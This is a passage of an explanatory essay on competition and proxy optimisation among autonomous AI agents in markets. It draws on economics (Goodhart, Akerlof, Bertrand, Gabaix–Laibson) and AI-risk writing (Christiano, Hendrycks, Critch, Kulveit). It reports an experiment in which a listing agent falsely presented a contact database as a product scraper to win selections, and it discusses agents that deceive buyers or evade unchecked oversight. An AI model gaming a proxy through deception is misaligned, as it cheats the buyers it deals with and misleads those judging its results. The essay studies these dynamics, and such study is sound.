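# Competition and Proxy Optimisation Among Autonomous AI Agents in the Economy

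## Agents, proxies and the ways competition can fail

An AI agent is a system that takes many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. Companies have begun to use agents to set prices, write product listings, choose which software tools to buy and, in a few trials, run small businesses. The other party to a deal is often also an agent, working for a different principal.

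Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built an experimental market of this kind in *Toolflation*, in which agents sold data tools to other agents. One tool was a database of contact details for Amazon sellers. The buying agents wanted facts about products, such as a price or a bestseller rank, and the database could answer none of their 360 questions. The listing agent's only objective was to get the tool selected more often in the next round, and its prompt neither encouraged exaggeration nor asked for honesty. At first the listing described a seller database, with some extra keywords, and no buyer chose it. From the fourth round the agent presented the database as a product scraper (a program that collects product data from web pages), with an opening sentence and a list of fields copied from competitors. Buyers then selected it as many as 53 times a round. Twice the agent went back to describing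 a seller database, and both times buyers stopped selecting it until the agent copied the scrapers again.

That agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agents running on four other models, with the same tool and instruction, ended the run with listings that described a seller database. They got no selections, which is the right result for a tool that answers nothing. So the market rewarded a false description, and whether an agent gained that reward depended on its model. The wider question is which of those two facts matters more. If many agents compete, each pursuing a measurable proxy for what people want, does the competition push an economy toward extractive or short-term behaviour?

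Extraction here means gaining by making others worse off rather than by producing something they value. In a real store that bills per use, the vendor of the contact database would collect a fee and the buyer would get nothing for it. The agent obeyed its principal, who asked for selections and got them at the expense of outsiders. An agent that fails its own principal is a different problem, and solving it would not help the buyers.

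### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The number of selections is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted. Principals use proxies because they cannot write down everything they care about. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to the problem in economics that no employment contract covers every case. Markets rely on proxies too. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, treats profit as a proxy for value to consumers, much as test scores are a proxy for learning. A proxy has to be collected on a finite budget. It also has to be ready in time to decide who wins, so it leaves out consequences that appear later. A company's quarterly earnings, for example, contain little information about a product that will fail in three years. Braganza adds that any proxy used to decide a competition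 becomes a target for the competitors.

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". More precisely, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it hard. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who put forward the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy.

How badly it stops depends on the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses about the simplest model possible,

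M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Suppose G and ξ are independent, follow normal bell curves around zero and vary equally. An option that scores 4 on the measure then has an expected true value of 2. Half the apparent gain is error, which is disappointing, but picking the highest score still beats picking at random. Now let the discrepancy have a much fatter tail than the goal, so that enormous errors turn up more often than enormous successes. The very top scores then come mostly from error, and the paper proves that among them the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated. Past that point, pushing the measure higher makes the real outcome worse.

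The model does not specify where the errors come from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, is the half-error case above. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, some of whom cannot play. In extremal Goodhart, strong optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. A shop can raise sales for a while with clearer photographs and better descriptions, but once it has made those improvements, exaggeration may be the only way left to raise them. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that has no effect on the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own aims manipulates the proxy. The contact database looks like regressional Goodhart to me-too vendors but like adversarial Goodhart to its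 buyers, because the buyers used the listing's text as their proxy for what a tool could do, and a seller competing for their custom wrote that text.

A proxy can shape a market even if nobody aims at it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. After a while, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them far-sighted, although they were lucky. Alchian argued that market selection works on firms in the same way, so that those that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever they were trying to do. Among agents, this would mean that profitable ones survive and get copied while unprofitable ones vanish. Braganza cites a model of academic science by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which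 careless methods take over a field because they yield more publications, even though no scientist changes methods in response to the incentive.

Economic theory does not quite support the claim that markets select for whatever is most profitable, partly because selection can only act on behaviour that someone already exhibits. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews further complications. The policy that gives a firm the best chance of survival differs from the one that maximises its expected profit, since paying out earnings to the owners leaves less to absorb a run of losses. Prices also shift as one type of firm grows, which changes which firms are profitable, and in some models inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. Any claim that the market will select for a behaviour therefore needs an argument specific to that market.

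### What competition needs in order to serve buyers

Competition can still benefit buyers. A seller who charges too much or makes a poor product loses customers to one who does better, so sellers have a reason to lower costs and improve goods even if they care nothing for their customers. The formal version is a theorem that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to bring real markets closer to those conditions in one respect, because an agent can check many more offers than a person would bother to.

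They also describe how agents could distort market prices. An agent that shops for a person will sometimes misjudge what the person wants. If these errors are independent and average out, and each buyer is small, prices still reflect what people want. If many buyers use agents with the same bias, the errors add up and prices drift away from what people want. This would be a systemic outcome, an effect on a whole market that cannot be inferred from any single agent's behaviour.

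Some of the ideal conditions have nothing to do with AI. One is that those who cause costs must bear them. Suppose a price-comparison agent requests every page of a small shop's website ten thousand times a night. Its principal gets fresh prices, and the shop pays for the extra server capacity. Economists call this cost an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction and is not included in the price. Competition makes the problem worse if rivals that request pages less often end up with staler data.

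Buyers must also be able to judge quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to show how much can go wrong when they can't ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the single most important contribution to its field when explaining the economics prize that Akerlof shared.

In his example, using round numbers, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality. At a price of $1,000, owners offer the cars they value below $1,000. These are worth an average of $500 to the owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners withdraw the better cars, and the average car on offer is worth only about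 $560 to a buyer, so buyers refuse again. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof concluded that the harm from dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that never takes place because buyers cannot tell which sellers are honest. This applies well beyond cars. He also saw that a merchant could profit from reducing this harm by recognising good cars and guaranteeing them. Tang and colleagues compare the worst of their tool markets to a market for lemons, except that prices there were fixed, so good tools lost their customers but stayed in the market.

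Honest sellers may not all stay honest, because their situation can have the form of a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, two suspects are held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Two sellers of software tools can face the same problem. Suppose they share a hundred customers worth $1 each, and inflating a listing costs the seller $10 in refunds and complaints.

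| | The other seller is honest | The other seller inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **Being honest earns** | $50 | $20 |
| **Inflating earns** | $70 | $40 |

Each seller earns more by inflating, whatever the other does, so both inflate and earn $40 each when they could have earned $50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition for such a game as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone ($70), R is the reward for mutual cooperation ($50), P is the punishment for mutual defection ($40) and S is the payoff of the lone cooperator ($20). The entry points out that plain exchange also has this form, since each party would do best to receive the other's goods and keep its own. Functioning markets mostly get round this problem with contracts, deposits and reputations. Repetition also helps, because a player can respond to a defection in a later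 round.

A prisoner's dilemma among sellers is not, on its own, evidence of harm to the public, because the table leaves out the customers. If "inflates" were replaced with "cuts the price", the sellers would face the same dilemma, but the buyers would gain from it.

Economists trace the standard model of price cutting to Joseph Bertrand in 1883. Machado's *Bertrand Model* assumes that two firms set prices at the same time, their products are identical, each unit costs both firms the same, either firm could serve every customer, and customers go to the cheaper one. In an example from a Macmillan textbook, two shops sell the same games console, which costs each of them $150. If one charges $180, the other can take the whole market at $179, and the incentive to undercut lasts until the price reaches $150. In this model, two sellers are enough to give buyers the same price as perfect competition.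 That result depends on the remaining condition, that no seller controls the price, and two sellers could undo it by reaching an understanding.

### Three outcomes under one phrase

A "race to the bottom" is competition in which each party lowers a standard to keep up, leaving all or most worse off. Writers on AI agents use the phrase loosely. Hadfield and Koh, for instance, apply it to bargaining, where each principal might choose an ever more stubborn agent until the agents destroy the gains a deal would have brought. In markets where agents sell, people tend to confuse three outcomes, all of which the two console shops can illustrate.

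The shops might deceive or exploit outsiders. One shop sells refurbished consoles as new, or dumps its electronic waste on a neighbour, and the other does the same to keep up. This is a race to the bottom in the proper sense, and it can happen without much change in price.

They might instead undercut each other until they fail. Bertrand's model does not predict prices below $150, where a shop loses money on every sale. But $150 covers only the console, not rent or wages, so a shop that sells at that price can still go bankrupt, even though the market looks ideal to buyers. A shop might also price below $150 on purpose, hoping to outlast its rival, or by mistake, because its pricing agent has the costs wrong. Destructive undercutting is price cutting below cost that drives sellers into bankruptcy.

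The two sellers might instead stop competing. Both charge $220, and each leaves its price alone because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. If they do this without an explicit agreement, it is tacit collusion, which can last when sellers meet repeatedly and care enough about future profits.

Undercutting lowers prices and collusion raises them, so they cannot both affect the same good at once. But a price war can lead to high prices later if only one seller survives it. A remedy for one problem may also worsen the other. A legal minimum price, for example, would protect shops from ruin but also give sellers who want to collude a price floor. Evidence that an agent lies in its listings does not show how it will set prices, which is a reason to keep the evidence on each outcome separate.

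### Four views

People who have thought about economies of agents disagree about where competition leads.

One view is that competition selects for extraction because, where exploiting others is profitable, the agents that do it grow and get copied while the restrained ones disappear, whatever their principals intended.

A second view is that competition limits extraction because buyers can compare offers and leave, and that they will do so more readily once their own agents search for them.

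A third view is that collusion is the more likely harm, because capable agents that compete repeatedly can work out that none of them profits from a price war.

The fourth position is that rules and training decide the outcome. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They expect agents to trade too fast for direct human oversight, but argue that people can still design the markets those agents trade in.

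## The view that competition selects for extraction

The idea that competition can destroy something all the competitors value is older than AI agents. *Meditations on Moloch*, a widely read 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates it with imaginary rats that arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Some rats then give up art to spend longer looking for food, and they starve slightly less often than the rats that still make art. After many generations no rat makes art, although none of them intended that outcome.

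Alexander's general rule is that when competitors optimise for one thing, one of them eventually gets a chance to "throw some other value under the bus" to get more of it. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once everyone has taken it, the value is gone and their relative positions are the same as before.

Alexander did not think markets had already reached this point. He thought they were held back by spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination through such things as laws and customs. In one of his examples, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia would cut any corner to beat its rivals. If the coffee gets too bad, Americans stop buying it, and if wages get too low, nobody comes to pick it. But customers can't punish the plantation for using a toxic pesticide they have never heard of, and the pickers lose their protection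 when a robot can do the job for less. Technology worried Alexander because it removes such limits. A sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each baby, and he remarked that the world would be in trouble if such sects could copy and paste themselves. Owners of AI agents can copy them in this way.

Later writers have extended the argument to AI. Put together, their work and Alexander's give six premises:

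1. People judge sellers by proxies, and a strong enough search for a high score ends in manipulation. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argues this in *What failure looks like* (2019).
2. Sooner or later, some competitor can raise its score by giving up something that people value. This is Alexander's step.
3. Owners copy the agents that score well and drop the rest, so the sacrifice spreads whether or not anyone intends it. Alchian argued this about firms, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies it to AI.
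4. Owners judge agents on recent results, so behaviour that pays off late disappears early. The nearest formal model is the economist Jeremy Stein's account of short-sighted company managers (1989).
5. A competitor that holds back alone only loses its place to another. The AI researcher Andrew Critch develops this point in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).
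6. Economies have served people largely because they needed people as workers and customers, and AI weakens that need. This comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

If all six hold, an economy of competing agents moves toward extraction even if nobody in it wants that. Some of the six could hold without the others. For example, a market can reward false listings in an economy that still employs everyone.

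### When the score is easier to raise than the value

Christiano gives the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. A persuader can use trial and error, testing many approaches and keeping whichever works. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to advance measurable goals much faster than goals that are hard to measure.

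For companies, the measurable goal is profit. Christiano predicts that pursuing it will eventually mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft." He expects people to prevent this for a while with better metrics and new restrictions. But he thinks that as the economy grows more complex, devising these fixes will become too hard for human reasoning and will itself turn into trial and error towards some measurable goal.

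A small example shows how competition on a poor measure leads to a bad product. Suppose two sellers each have 10 hours to work on a software tool. Each hour spent on quality adds 3 to the tool's value to a buyer and 1 to its visible score. Each hour spent on presentation adds 2 to the score and nothing to the value. Buyers see only the scores and choose the tool with the higher one, splitting evenly if the scores are equal.

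| How the sellers spend their hours | Scores | Customers | Value to each buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on quality | 10 and 10 | Half each | 30 |
| One on quality, one on presentation | 10 and 20 | All go to the presenter | 0 |
| Both on presentation | 20 and 20 | Half each | 0 |

The sellers can switch gradually. A seller who moves one hour from quality to presentation scores 11 against 10 and takes every customer. The rival then moves two hours, scores 12 and takes them back. Every hour moved makes that seller's tool worth 3 less, and the process stops only when neither seller has any hours left to move. The sellers then share the market as they did at the start, but the value buyers get has fallen from 30 to zero.

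Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem inside firms in 1991. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does best to pay a small bonus or a flat wage, assuming the worker will do a reasonable amount of every task without a bonus. In the standard example, teachers who earn more when test scores rise may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

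The comparison suggests that a market may be harder to fix than a firm. An employer who sees that a bonus is doing damage can reduce it. When buyers choose between two sellers by score, nobody has similar authority over the reward for a high score, unless the sellers use a platform that controls the ranking.

The example also depends heavily on its numbers. If buyers had a better test, on which an hour spent on quality added 3 to the score, the same competition would push both sellers to spend all 10 hours on quality. AI could move the numbers either way, since a seller's agent can search for more persuasive wording and a buyer's agent can run more tests. Christiano expects manipulation to win in the long run, but his essay includes no measurement of how fast each side improves.

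### How a small advantage spreads

The two sellers chose their hours deliberately, but Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the same drift can happen without such a choice. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three, because firms will give their agents different instructions, build new agents by adapting old ones, and keep those that work.

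Hendrycks predicts that selfish behaviour will spread. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent's own kind multiply, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. In one of his examples, a company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some things that are illegal and profitable, so its best option is at least as profitable as the first agent's and sometimes more so. This leaves out customers who would pay extra to deal with an agent that can't cheat them. Hendrycks adds that an agent may spread by only appearing useful, if its owner can't tell the difference.

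The advantage can be small. Suppose agents under the looser rule start with 1% of a market, and their business grows by a factor of 1.05 per round relative to everyone else's. The ratio of their share to the remainder then rises by that factor each round, and they reach half the market after n rounds, where

(0.01 / 0.99) × 1.05ⁿ = 1, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

These agents take 50 rounds to reach about 10% of the market but only 44 more to reach half, so an observer at round 50 might wrongly think the problem contained. The whole process takes 94 years if a round is a year, but about three months if owners review and replace their agents every day. It can happen without any agent wanting market share or any owner preferring loose rules, as long as owners copy whatever sold best. Alchian's firms spread in the same way, but a good manager in 1950 could not be copied in seconds, as an agent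 can.

The calculation is weak because it assumes the 5% advantage stays constant. Hendrycks gives the cuckoo as an example of successful deception, because it tricks other birds into raising its chicks. But this works only while other birds are plentiful. Similarly, false listings are profitable only while buyers trust listings, and buyers will trust them less as more turn out to be false. If the advantage disappears once a fifth of sellers cheat, cheating stops spreading at that point. That is much better than cheaters taking over the market, though in a market like Akerlof's, that much cheating might still drive out honest trade.

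Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander seems to treat people as 100% selfish, and that lowering the figure to 95% would remove much of the pessimism. Among agents, the effect of that extra 5% of kindness depends heavily on who has it. Kinder sellers don't help much if owners go on copying the harshest 1%, but kinder buyers could help more, because a buyer who will search a little longer to avoid a cheat changes which behaviour is profitable. A firm with comfortable profits has what Alexander meant by spare resources and can afford to be less ruthless than its rivals for years, so his argument applies best where margins are thin.

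### Why late gains may not count

Even an honest agent can neglect the long term. Whether competition rewards this neglect depends on the rule that determines which agents survive.

Suppose an owner runs two agents and, at the end of each month, replaces the one that earned less with a copy of the other. The first agent earns $10 every month. The second spends its first month fixing products and answering complaints. It earns $8 that month and would earn $14 in every later month. The owner replaces the second agent after the first month, although it would have been ahead by $22 to $20 after two months and by $64 to $50 after five.

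Bankruptcy works in the same way, since an agent that runs out of money in March can't collect what satisfied customers would have paid in June. An agent that plans ahead and faces a 10% chance of removal every month would value a dollar due in a year at about 28 cents (0.9¹²), even before interest. Agents that don't plan ahead also end up favouring early income, because the patient agents have been removed and can't be copied.

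Stein's 1989 model shows that short-sightedness can persist even when nobody is fooled. Managers in the model care about both today's share price and the company's long-run value. They can raise this year's earnings by sacrificing a larger amount later, for example by putting off maintenance, and investors can't see them do it. Suppose a company really earns $100 million and investors expect every company to add $10 million this way. Investors then correctly read a report of $110 million as $100 million. But if a manager refuses to inflate the figure and reports $100 million, investors read it as $90 million. So all the managers inflate their earnings, and every company later loses more than it added, even though share prices are correct.

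Stein's managers act short-sightedly because they look ahead to the share price, whereas the patient agent in the example is deleted. In both cases, whoever judges performance sees current earnings but can't see what produced them. For agents, this is often an owner, who can choose a longer trial period or give a new agent some cash to survive a bad month. Short-termism is therefore easier to fix than the proxy problem, at least for an owner who isn't about to run out of money.

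### Pressure that no single firm controls

However, owners may not feel free to be patient if their competitors are not. Critch illustrates this with a story he calls the production web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with each other, in materials, construction and precision manufacturing, until together they can operate without input from anyone else. They sell people many goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against them, because competition law is based on harm to consumers. Their boards can no longer tell "whether these companies are serving or merely appeasing humanity". Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

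Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks, which the companies abandoned in the original story, automate themselves to keep up. He calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process moving toward the same result. Critch concludes that making each agent well behaved is worthwhile but won't be enough unless someone also reduces that pressure.

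A reader of the post objected that a company whose agents faithfully serve its shareholders could automate just as completely and trade just as fast as its rivals, so it need not end up using its resources against the shareholders' interests. This is a good objection where shareholders are concerned, because competition explains why companies automate but not why they stop serving their owners, which takes some further failure of control. The objection is much weaker for people who own no shares and rely on the same drinking water, because a company can harm them through externalities while serving its owners perfectly.

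*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives an economic account of how such costs build up ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. Early AI products succeeded where a person could check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. As agents take on longer tasks, more of the work falls into what the paper calls the "runaway risk zone", where automation is cheap but checking costs more than people can afford. Using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots.

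Deploying unverified agents then becomes what the paper calls "privately rational". Suppose an agent saves a firm $100 a month, and checking its work thoroughly costs $60. Unchecked, its mistakes do $90 of damage on average, of which $20 falls on the firm and $70 on other people. The firm makes $40 if it checks and $80 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to skip the checks. When the damage to other people is included, the net benefit is $40 with checking and only $10 without. If rivals pass their savings on in lower prices, a firm that insists on checking may make less than $40. The conclusion reverses if the firm has to pay for all the damage, which is why Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules. They also expect verification to become a competitive advantage for firms that do it well, so they don't regard the bad outcome as inevitable.

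Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest claim. Like Alexander, they use the example of coffee, which people can reliably buy because they have money, mainly from their ability to do useful work. By their figures, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy and payments for labour around 60%. People also steer the economy deliberately, for instance through boycotts and strikes, but the paper puts more weight on the unplanned influence that comes from being needed.

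If AI replaces most labour, that influence shrinks, and competition discourages firms from protecting it. The paper describes pressure on decision-makers to reduce human involvement and predicts that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." In its milder scenario, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through share ownership or government payments, but lose their say over what the economy produces. In its severe scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

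None of this requires an agent to lie. Honest agents that serve whoever can pay would still neglect people who can't, so experiments on false listings provide little evidence about whether Kulveit and colleagues are right. Such experiments do bear on one of their claims, that where markets already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may follow those rewards more effectively than people do. Their broader forecast depends on AI replacing human work across most of the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while firms still needed large numbers of workers, people would keep much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

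### Are AI systems bred or left to evolve?

The most developed objection to the selection argument comes from two philosophers, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who nonetheless take evolution seriously as a source of danger. In a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures that works as well in software as in living things. He considers this worry better founded than the popular argument that any sufficiently intelligent machine will seek power because power helps with almost every goal.

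But Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, deny that AI development resembles evolution in the wild. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and argue that directed evolution is much less Darwinian than the blind evolution that produced lions and cuckoos. In a talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to the domestication of animals instead. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and he thinks developers can select AI systems for helpfulness in the same way, even in a fierce commercial race.

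Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich use it to mean drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Hendrycks uses it for any behaviour that spreads an agent at the expense of others, whether or not a drive causes it. An agent bred to obey can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense if its owner profits from the harm it does. One example is the listing agent that passed off a contact database as a product scraper. Domestication is therefore a good answer to the fear that agents will turn on their owners, but not to the fear that owners will use them for extraction.

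Breeders also get traits they didn't select for. People who bred pugs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe, even though they could see every puppy. A firm that selects its agents by sales sees only the sales, so it may never find out that its best-selling agent succeeded by hiding the cancellation button.

According to a summary of his talk reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Boudry accepts that AI systems would be dangerous if people let them "go feral" under truly blind evolution. It is less clear how much a human breeder must do before evolution is no longer blind. Suppose a firm writes a script that deletes the least profitable tenth of its agents every night and copies the most profitable tenth with small changes. A person chose the rule, but nobody looks at how the surviving agents behave. Hendrycks expects firms to drift towards arrangements like this, because close supervision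 looks like a waste of money after months without a visible error. The cost of checking, which is central to Catalini and colleagues' model, would then largely determine whether a firm selects its agents for how they behave or just runs whichever ones survive.

The dispute has continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in 2026 that AI capable of evolving could bring about a new major transition in evolution. One of their two scenarios is deliberate breeding, so they don't dispute that people can do the selecting. Boudry answered that such AI is domesticated and not yet a Darwinian threat, and Müller and his colleagues replied that the threat is too serious to leave to intuition. Two other philosophers, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, hold that evolving AI is dangerous for reasons other than selfishness, which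 fits the tame but deceptive listing agent rather well. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) object that most warnings about evolving AI are abstract. They ran selection on simulated agents, whose accuracy collapsed in a market that charged them only for the length of their answers.

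## The view that competition restrains extraction

In the selection argument, sellers keep getting better at raising their scores while buyers choose much as before. Defenders of competition expect agents to change buying more than selling. People skip the terms of a contract, forget to cancel free trials and accept the insurance that a travel site adds at the last step of a booking. Firms earn money from these lapses, and they would lose it if buyers had agents that read every term and never forgot a date.

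### Hidden fees and inattentive buyers

Competition can fail to end hidden fees, even though a rival could expose them to win customers. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why with an example of two hotels. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests compare room prices without thinking about parking, telephone calls or room service, but each guest then spends $20 on these extras, which cost the hotel nothing in the example. Competition therefore pushes the advertised price down to $80.

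A rival chain, Transparent, now offers rooms at $100 with free extras and warns everyone about Hilton's charges. A guest who heeds the warning can still stay at Hilton for $80 and avoid the charges by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis, an inconvenience she would pay $10 to avoid. Hilton therefore costs her $90 in effect, which is less than Transparent's $100, so she stays at Hilton. The warning has cost Hilton money and brought Transparent no customers, so neither chain has a reason to give it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it holds even when many hotels compete and advertising is free.

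What can break the pattern is a rise in the number of attentive guests. A hotel can charge $20 for the extras, which only inattentive guests will pay, or $10, which is low enough that attentive guests stop avoiding them. If α is the share of guests who are inattentive, the high price brings in 20α per guest and the low price brings in 10. Hiding a high price pays only when

20α > 10, so α > 1/2

In general, the threshold share of attentive customers is the cost of avoiding the fee divided by the highest fee a firm can charge. The model predicts that hotels would openly charge $90 for the room and $10 for the extras if agents made more than half the guests attentive.

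However, agents would also make fees easier to avoid, which in this model gives the hotel more reason to keep them high. Suppose an agent cuts the inconvenience of avoiding the fees from $10 to $1. The hotel would have to sell the extras for $1 to tempt attentive guests, so it does better to keep charging $20 until only 5% of guests are inattentive. If half the guests use agents, the room price settles at $90. Guests with agents pay $91, counting the inconvenience, and the others pay $110, which is $10 more than they paid when nobody had an agent. So agents could protect their users while making things worse for everyone else, at least until almost everyone has one.

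Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this worry in a simulated car-rental market. Language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The contract included a refuelling charge, which a renter could avoid only by driving to a pump, and a pre-ticked add-on, which an assistant could cancel online. Half the renters received assistants. While the sellers' terms stayed fixed, assistants with the power to cancel saved their users $13.70 per day. Sellers then raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and cut their fees, which reduced the saving to $8.70. Of that, $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car. A simpler model had forecast that renters without assistants would pay $3.60 a day more. They paid only 38 cents more, an amount too small to distinguish from zero, because the fee cuts applied to them too.

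Two details make the experiment less reassuring. The simulated renters read the terms on 83% of days, while field studies find that at most 1% of shoppers open a software licence. In a variant with renters who never read, half the sellers obstructed cancellation and people without assistants paid $5.60 more, although the margin of error on that figure included zero. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, timely cancellation by renters with assistants fell from 97% to 13%, so reading every term helps little if the agent can't act on what it reads.

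### What cheaper comparison would change

Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, expects agents' effect on product quality to matter more than their effect on fees. In notes that the economist Tyler Cowen published on his blog (Cowen (2026), in *The economics of agents*), Collison calls companies "the original superintelligence", because a company can put far more thought into a sale than its customer can. He asks how markets would look if people spent at least ten hours researching everything they bought, and answers that agents would act as "a kind of structural subsidy for product quality". Agents would in effect give buyers the better test they lacked in the earlier example of the two tool sellers. He is less sure who would gain overall. People who forget to cancel subscriptions now subsidise those who remember, and that subsidy would shrink.

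Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, put the same hope in terms of transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs explain much about how firms and markets are organised. Agents could do most of this work at very little cost. A family might buy a home once a decade from people who sell homes every day, and an agent could give the family the benefit of experience from millions of earlier sales. Shahidi and colleagues think the case for agents is strongest in markets where firms profit from customers' limited time and reasoning, for example by selling mobile phone plans that don't suit how people use their phones. As agents move demand towards better products, firms would also have more reason to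 invest in what people want and less to invest in persuading them.

Shahidi and colleagues also predict new frictions. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, applicants apply everywhere, and employers struggle to find the right person. Sellers may also make their offers harder to compare. Economists once expected the internet to bring prices together, as in Bertrand's model, but sellers found ways to confuse shoppers, and price differences remained.

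Better comparison can even raise prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who can give too little weight to differences in quality when they compare products unaided, which limits how much the seller of the best product can charge. An agent that gives quality its full weight lets that seller charge more. The buyer gets something better for the money, so a higher price in this case is weak evidence of extraction.

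More basically, agents may not resist sales tactics as well as Shahidi and colleagues expect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI shoppers chose between two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, one of which carried an extra selling cue. With the strongest cues, the shoppers kept choosing the product with the cue until it cost about 13% to 22% more. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of manipulative page design, raises the possibility that the reasoning and adaptability that make web agents more capable also make them easier to steer, in which case more capable models would not necessarily be better buyers.

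### Why a seller might keep its promises

Even a buyer who reads the terms carefully can't tell whether a seller will deliver what it promises. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the prospect of repeat business is enough to keep a seller honest without help from the courts.

A simplified version of their argument needs three quantities. An honest seller earns a margin m in every period. By cheating once it gains an extra G, but buyers find out and never return, so it loses the margin in every later period. The discount factor d is what a dollar due next period is worth today. The value of the lost margins is

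m·d + m·d² + m·d³ + … = m·d / (1 − d)

Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when the future profit a seller would lose by cheating is at least G, the gain from cheating. With a margin of $2 and a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is 2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = $18. The seller should therefore reject any chance to cheat that would gain it less than $18, even if it places no value on honesty itself.

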